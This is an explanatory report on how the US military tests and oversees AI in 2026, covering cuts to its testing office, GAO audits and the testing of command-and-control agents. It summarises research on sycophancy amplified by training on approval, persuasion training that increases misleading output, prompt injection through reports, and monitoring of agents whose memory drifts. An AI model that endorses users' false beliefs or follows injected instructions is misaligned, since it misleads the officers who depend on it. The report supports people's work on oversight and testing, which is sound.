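The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. It describes military AI as a race and directs the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It also requires officials to eliminate "blockers" where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. These blockers include test and evaluation, as well as obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring.

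The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Although Manual 5000.101 implements several laws, it is department policy, so the board could presumably waive the rule on withheld test data but not the legal duty to complete operational testing of a major weapon. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting now count as "operational risks".

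Another order calls for the latest commercial AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. This deadline covers models from outside vendors, not the Navy's sonar classifiers. Most of the vendor models are generative, so the tightest deadline applies mainly to the kind of AI that the binding test manual does not cover.

Parts of the strategy could make military AI more reliable. Officials who refuse a data request from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, must justify the refusal within seven days. That could give developers access to archives that agencies have withheld. The strategy also calls for feedback from operators within days instead of years.

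It is less clear how the department will know whether the resulting updates are better. The strategy requires it to measure deployment speed, cycle time, system usage and mission impact, and makes the last two the main basis for future funding. Mission impact could include the share of mines found, if someone measures it. Usage is a poor substitute because a crew that accepts every output, including wrong ones, also uses the system heavily.

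### The dispute over the test office

In May 2025, before the strategy, Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that the office did redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that this affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the order cut the staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The department expects to save more than $300 million a year.

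CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also argues that test procedures need to change. It recommends adapting safety policies to make testing more efficient, because a failure in an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human life from one in a crewed system. For example, a mine-hunting drone can hit a rock without killing anyone. The argument does not apply to missed mines, which could kill people on a ship that follows the drone through the channel.

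In a December 2025 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also recommended changing testing by involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and seeking users' views throughout development. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. These changes could shorten development by helping testers find faults sooner, but would give them more work.

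The case against the cuts rests largely on another audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). According to its published summary, the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

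Members of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees used the audit to demand that Hegseth reverse the cuts. Their August 2026 letter, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released, gives these figures:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per authorised civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

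The last row is calculated from the other two and is only a rough guide to workload, because military staff also oversee programmes. The starting figure of 126 is higher than the press's total of 94 because it counts authorised posts, some of which were probably vacant.

The order also ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the department's raw test data. Staff told GAO they lost access to its central data for about two months. Such archives are especially valuable for AI systems that change often, because testers need old results to tell whether a new version is worse.

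Programmes can also avoid the office altogether. By February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. GAO was concerned that the armed services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing.

By the end of July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website. The lawmakers argue that Congress has always intended the public to have them. They add in their letter that by May 2026 the department had not given Congress any analysis to justify the reorganisation. In *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, Terrill (2026) summarises the dispute as one in which the Pentagon promises savings and critics warn of costly mistakes.

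The evidence that oversight capacity has fallen is strong. The effect on weapons is not yet known, because undocumented faults are not counted and serious ones may take years to emerge. The claim that the old office delayed useful tools may be easier to check. The department could list the systems that waited for DOT&E, how long each waited and what the tests found.

The remaining AI oversight has also moved closer to the officials responsible for speed. In August 2025 the department moved CDAO, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office publishes the developmental testing guidebooks and runs the Barrier Removal Board. The arrangement could help testers join projects early, but it also makes one official responsible for removing obstacles and for much of the decision about which ones are necessary.

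### The October 2026 audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department applies its Responsible AI policy. The policy grew out of ethical principles adopted in 2020. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The tenets have less force than Manual 5000.101. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction".

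GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, about one use of AI each. These uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multistep tasks with little supervision. The survey ran from June to August 2025, and GAO updated its descriptions of the ten cases until March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

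| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 had none |
| Oversight bodies set up in guidance | 9 had at least begun |

The answers on monitoring are the most relevant to reliability. Since the previous December, Manual 5000.101 had required a monitoring plan for the systems it covers, yet three officials could not say whether monitoring would take place. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the manual may not apply to all ten. The four officials who had identified no risks may have had safe systems, or may not have looked hard enough.

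GAO cautions that the ten cases do not represent the whole department. Officials counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and thought the true total was probably higher, so the survey covered fewer than 3 percent of the department's AI uses. Even if GAO had drawn the cases at random, three uncertain answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

The findings on staffing do not depend on the sample. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for Responsible AI work at CDAO, including an AI ethicist. The office had filled three by February 2026, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the current restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete.

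The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, reports that during that period officials from four parts of the department had problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other organisations' practices while setting up its own oversight. Regular meetings would not solve other problems. The Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force found that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind contractors' proprietary models. Under the test manual, testers should seek access to such information through contracts, which is easier before a programme signs them.

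GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the shortage of staff. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations. The department agreed with both new recommendations but had implemented neither by 22 October. Its inspector general had already begun a follow-up evaluation of AI recommendations in June, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026).

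GAO surveyed officials and did not test their models, so an audit of this kind can establish that a council did not meet or that posts were vacant, but not how many mines a classifier misses. A programme may have complete paperwork but a poor classifier, or no oversight body but a good classifier. Vacant posts make it less likely that someone will notice whether the classifier is good or poor.

Auditors could assess performance more directly without running tests themselves. For a sample of fielded models, they could ask which version the testers examined, how many independent targets the withheld set contained, and whether error rates at sea matched the test results. A programme that could not answer would have no sound basis for claiming that its model was reliable. The Defense Department and four other agencies already find this work hard. In another audit, GAO listed early testing and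 continuous evaluation among the challenges they faced when buying AI.

### British and NATO rules

The British Ministry of Defence's policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) also requires regular review and testing of the limits within which an AI system performs acceptably, particularly when the system learns or moves to a new context. A classifier that the Royal Navy moved from sandy bays to a rocky strait would therefore need to be reviewed and tested again, even if nobody had retrained it. The ministry's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), turns the policy's principles into instructions that defence organisations must follow.

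The NATO allies adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. It commits them to testing AI within well-defined uses throughout its life cycle, through NATO or national certification. They also agreed to keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Unlike the American manual, neither NATO's principles nor the British ones specify a withheld test set. NATO leaves enforcement largely to its members, so two allied navies clearing the same strait could retest their classifiers to different standards.

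## Whether the same methods work for AI agents in command and control

Developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it tools, such as database searches and messaging, and letting it choose its own steps towards a goal. Many agents also keep a memory of earlier work. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which uses such agents in command and control, the work of directing forces on a mission. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department's announcement, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The announcement does not describe the tests, and the department's binding test manual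 excludes generative AI. Defense One (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how much confidence existing test methods could justify. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, and found eight assumptions that hold less well for agents. They based their conclusions on comparing descriptions of test methods with the known properties of agents, and did not measure any fielded system. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

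### A chain of actions instead of one answer

A mine classifier receives an image and returns a label. An agent that keeps unit assignments up to date might query a logistics database, read a weather report, get an ammunition estimate from another agent and then recommend a move. Each result affects what the agent does next. Testers have to judge the whole chain of steps, called a trajectory, because a sensible recommendation can follow from an unacceptable step, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

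Small error rates compound over a chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly only about 67 percent of the time, assuming that errors are independent and any error spoils the result. Real agents sometimes detect and correct their mistakes, but they can also build on them, so accuracy on single steps is a poor predictor of accuracy on the whole task.

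Engineers often justify confidence in a system with an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them and an argument connecting the two. A claim might be that an agent will not leave the main force unprotected, and the evidence might be 200 test runs. The argument is the reasoning for why those runs predict what the agent will do in the field. Richard and colleagues find that agents mainly weaken this argument. Testers can still run trials and record the results, but the fielded agent may have different tools, inputs and memories from the one they tested.

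### Four groups of assumptions

Specifiability means that testers can describe in advance what a system may do, what inputs it will receive and which other systems it will connect to. They can then group similar cases and test one from each group. Suppose an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before an attack, removing the unit that screens the main force. If testers group both as "reassign a unit", they could approve the agent without testing the dangerous case.

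Stability means that repeated trials test the same behaviour, that the objective stays fixed, and that old evidence remains valid until someone declares a change. Suppose an agent keeps a record of the ships around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. On Monday it infers that a contact is a fishing boat. By Thursday the officer on watch may be unable to tell that inference from an observation. The agent's memory has changed what it reports, but nobody has updated the software, so nothing triggers a new test.

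Composability means that tests of the parts reliably predict how the whole system behaves. A planning agent might delegate supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each could return a valid plan, but the supply plan might assume that a brigade stays in place until Friday while the strike plan moves it on Wednesday. The fault appears only when the plans are combined. Security can fail in the same way. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied with less than 3 percent of attacks on its own.

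Supervisability means that an officer has the time, authority and understanding of the system needed to stop it. An agent that proposes reassignments whenever a unit's status changes will produce the most proposals when the officer is busiest. If the officer approves most of them, the proposals may be good or the officer may be showing automation bias, as with a sailor who rejects few alarms.

### Ten narrower claims

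According to Richard and colleagues, the public record does not support a broad claim that an agent will behave reliably in command and control. They propose ten narrower claims that tests might support as methods mature.

| Group | Claim | What a test team might have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Bounded mission | The agent works for one role, such as planning resupply routes, in stated conditions |
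| Specifiability | Correct trajectory | Testers can find an invalid step behind an acceptable plan |
| Specifiability | Executable constraints | Software blocks any order to a screening unit that lacks an officer's approval |
| Stability | Discrimination | A change in behaviour exceeds the normal variation between runs |
| Stability | Diagnosis | Testers can trace the change to its source and tell adaptation from drift |
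| Stability | Correction | A withdrawn report stops affecting plans quickly enough |
| Composability | Composition | Tests of the assembled agents explain any departure from tests of the parts |
| Composability | Interfaces | Testers can observe and vary the messages between agents |
| Composability | Attribution and propagation | Testers can follow a planted error from agent to agent |
| Composability | Emergence | Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group |

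None of the ten claims covers supervisability. Testing it requires experiments with people, which were outside the study, and a measured baseline of the agent's normal behavior. The Pentagon's assurance that commanders "remain in charge of every decision" therefore depends on the group of assumptions for which the study offers no test.

Some of the proposed methods are also weak. Checking thousands of trajectories by hand is slow, so developers often use another language model as a judge. In the first expert-annotated benchmark of such judges, none did well on every type of task. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues think these judges are better for sorting cases for human review than for certifying an agent.

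### When memory changes the agent

To detect a change in an agent, testers need to know how much its behaviour normally varies, so they run the same scenario many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. Suppose a newly certified agent removes the screening unit in 2 of 50 runs. After six weeks of use, testers copy its memory and repeat the scenario. The agent now removes the unit in 12 of 50 runs. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. A rise from 2 to 4 would be within normal variation.

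Monitoring software can also check for unusual sequences of tool use while the agent is working. Like drift measures for classifiers, it needs a fixed reference so that a slow decline does not register as normal.

Next, the testers look for the cause. Logs show which memories and sources the agent used, but not which of them changed its behaviour. The testers can replay the scenario, removing one memory at a time and using recorded tool responses to keep the other inputs the same. If deleting a note that the commander "accepts risk on the flank" brings the rate back to 3 in 50, that note is the likely cause. The agent adapted as intended if the commander meant the remark as standing guidance, but it has drifted if the remark applied only to a single night when another unit was covering the flank. Its recommendations would look the same in both cases, so someone has to ask the commander.

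If the note is wrong, deleting it may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into summaries or passed it to other agents. A full correction requires determining which record is authoritative and fixing everything derived from the wrong one. The agents may issue bad plans before this is finished. Copies are much easier to trace if the software labels each memory with its source when creating it, but deployed systems seldom do this.

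The team then repeats the 50 runs to set a new baseline. It can also keep a frozen twin, a copy of the agent as certified, and periodically give both versions the same inputs from real missions. If they respond differently, accumulated memory has probably changed the agent's behaviour. Memory is meant to do that, so a difference is not necessarily a fault, and people still have to judge it.

Even a new baseline will go out of date. Richard and colleagues propose defining when evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, a test result could lapse after 60 days, or sooner if someone connects a new tool or the agent diverges too far from its twin. A named officer would then decide whether to retest, restrict or withdraw the agent. Probasco and colleagues similarly advise commanders to set criteria for continued use and to reassess frequently whether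 a unit can use its software properly. Nobody has established how much change should trigger a retest, so any figure, including 60 days, is a guess until someone measures how quickly agents change in service.

### What survives of the classifier loop

Much of the feedback loop for classifiers still applies to agents, but most steps need something more.

| Step | What still works | What agents also need |
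|---|---|---|
| Field | Release to one unit first | A saved copy of the memory, instructions and tool permissions |
| Observe | Sensor and software logs | Monitoring of whole trajectories |
| Report | Records of the version, inputs and user's reason | The trajectory and the memory at the time |
| Label | Ground truth for factual steps | Expert requirements for judging plans |
| Retrain | New training for faults in the model | Correction of memories, tools or instructions |
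| Validate | Withheld cases and comparisons on the same cases | Whole missions as trials, with repeated runs |
| Redeploy | Gradual release and rollback | Rollback of memory, and expiry conditions for evidence |

If an agent uses a mine classifier as a tool, testers can evaluate that classifier in the usual way. They can also check many of the agent's factual statements, such as whether a bridge is standing. Labelling is the step that most needs replacing, because a planning task may have no single correct answer.

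### Preferences and expert requirements

A camera can show whether a contact is a rock, but not which of two plans is better. A commander's preference between plans is useful because it shows developers how to weigh time, risk and losses, and setting those priorities is a commander's job. But it does not show that the preferred plan will work, for example that a bridge it depends on will hold. Two commanders may also disagree without either being wrong, so a model trained on their combined preferences could learn a compromise that neither wants.

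Experts can instead list what any sound answer must contain. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) does this for mission analysis, in which a military staff defines the problem before proposing a plan. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements. One requirement is that a brief point out the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a regime change that nobody has yet authorised.

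The best of 20 language models got 62 percent of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 percent of requirements whose answers appeared in a single document, but only 33 percent of those that called for a planning judgement. About 60 percent of the failures were outright omissions. These omissions are a problem for feedback based on approval, because a commander may approve a fluent brief without noticing them.

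The requirements are only a partial substitute for ground truth. Four trained planners graded the same 190 items and agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.42), splitting evenly on 26. No planners wrote their own briefs for comparison, so the results do not show whether the models did worse than a human staff. The models also received all the documents at once, so the main experiment did not test how agents search for information or use memory. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which markets decision-support software to armed forces.

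### Training on approval

In a common form of training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r is an answer's reward. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where β is the strength of the training.

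Suppose a commander wrongly believes that a bridge is intact. Before training, 20 percent of the model's plans use the bridge and 80 percent list it as down. When shown one of each, the commander prefers the plan that uses the bridge 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If all plans of the same kind earn the same reward, training with β = 1 raises the share that use the bridge to 40 percent, and training with β = 2 raises it to 65 percent. Training therefore makes false information more common, even though the commander never asked for it.

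This tendency to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs is called sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured how often publicly available reward models encourage it. For each factual question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On about 30 to 40 percent of questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The researchers suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, as a commander would, but they have not tested this.

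Training on approval is only one cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was already present before the models were trained on preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Keeping commanders' ratings out of the training data would therefore not guarantee a candid agent.

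Memory can have a similar effect without retraining. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Across 14 models, this increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An agent that remembers a commander's views might become more agreeable over time, although the experiment used single messages and no military users.

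Training can also reward persuasion. In an experiment with AI assistants described in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent but made misleading language more common. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, which could include fabrication. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on the methods of persuasion improved both behaviour and persuasiveness.

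None of these experiments trained a model on commanders' approval of military plans. Until someone does, a cautious approach would be to check a plan's facts and required contents first, and use the commander's preference only to choose among plans that pass. Officers who did not request the plans could check them.

### Narrow tasks, fixed tools and bounded missions

Developers can avoid some of these problems by building less ambitious agents. Probasco and colleagues argue that a clearly defined scope makes it easier to ensure that software works as intended, as with a tool that uses an image to work out what a sniper could see from a given point. They warn against an all-purpose "battle buddy" that analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to vehicles.

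An agent might be limited to proposing resupply routes in one region, using four approved databases and starting every mission with an empty memory. Testers could draw 60 missions at random from the stated conditions and run the agent once on each. If it made no unacceptable proposals, the rule of three would support the claim that its failure rate on such missions is below about 5 percent. If the agent kept its memory between missions, the result would apply only to its first mission.

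Fixed tools also let engineers enforce some rules with ordinary software. A program between the agent and its tools could block any order that lacks an officer's approval, and engineers could test that program without predicting the agent's reasoning. Richard and colleagues include bounded missions and executable constraints among their ten claims, so their findings partly support this approach.

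But the restrictions leave several problems unsolved. The contents of the four fixed databases can still change, and an enemy who can insert text into a report may be able to make the agent follow it as an instruction, even if the report has the correct format. The program that blocks unauthorised orders would not stop the agent from recommending a dangerous route, so an officer would still have to notice the danger. Makers of self-driving cars can state the roads, weather and speeds for which they have tested a vehicle, but in war an enemy will try to create conditions outside the stated limits.

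The restrictions also remove some of the reasons for using an agent. An agent that keeps no memory between missions cannot give the next watch an up-to-date picture, and one with a fixed list of sources cannot use a newly arrived unit's data until testers approve it.

The Pentagon plans to use agents for much more than resupply routes. Agent Network is meant to support battle management, targeting and commanders' decisions. The Jerusalem Post reports that the uses in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum range from sorting intelligence to partly or fully automated campaign planning. The department could still begin with a restricted agent and add one tool, data source or form of memory at a time, repeating the same missions after each addition. That would slow deployment but make it easier to identify which addition had changed the agent's behaviour.
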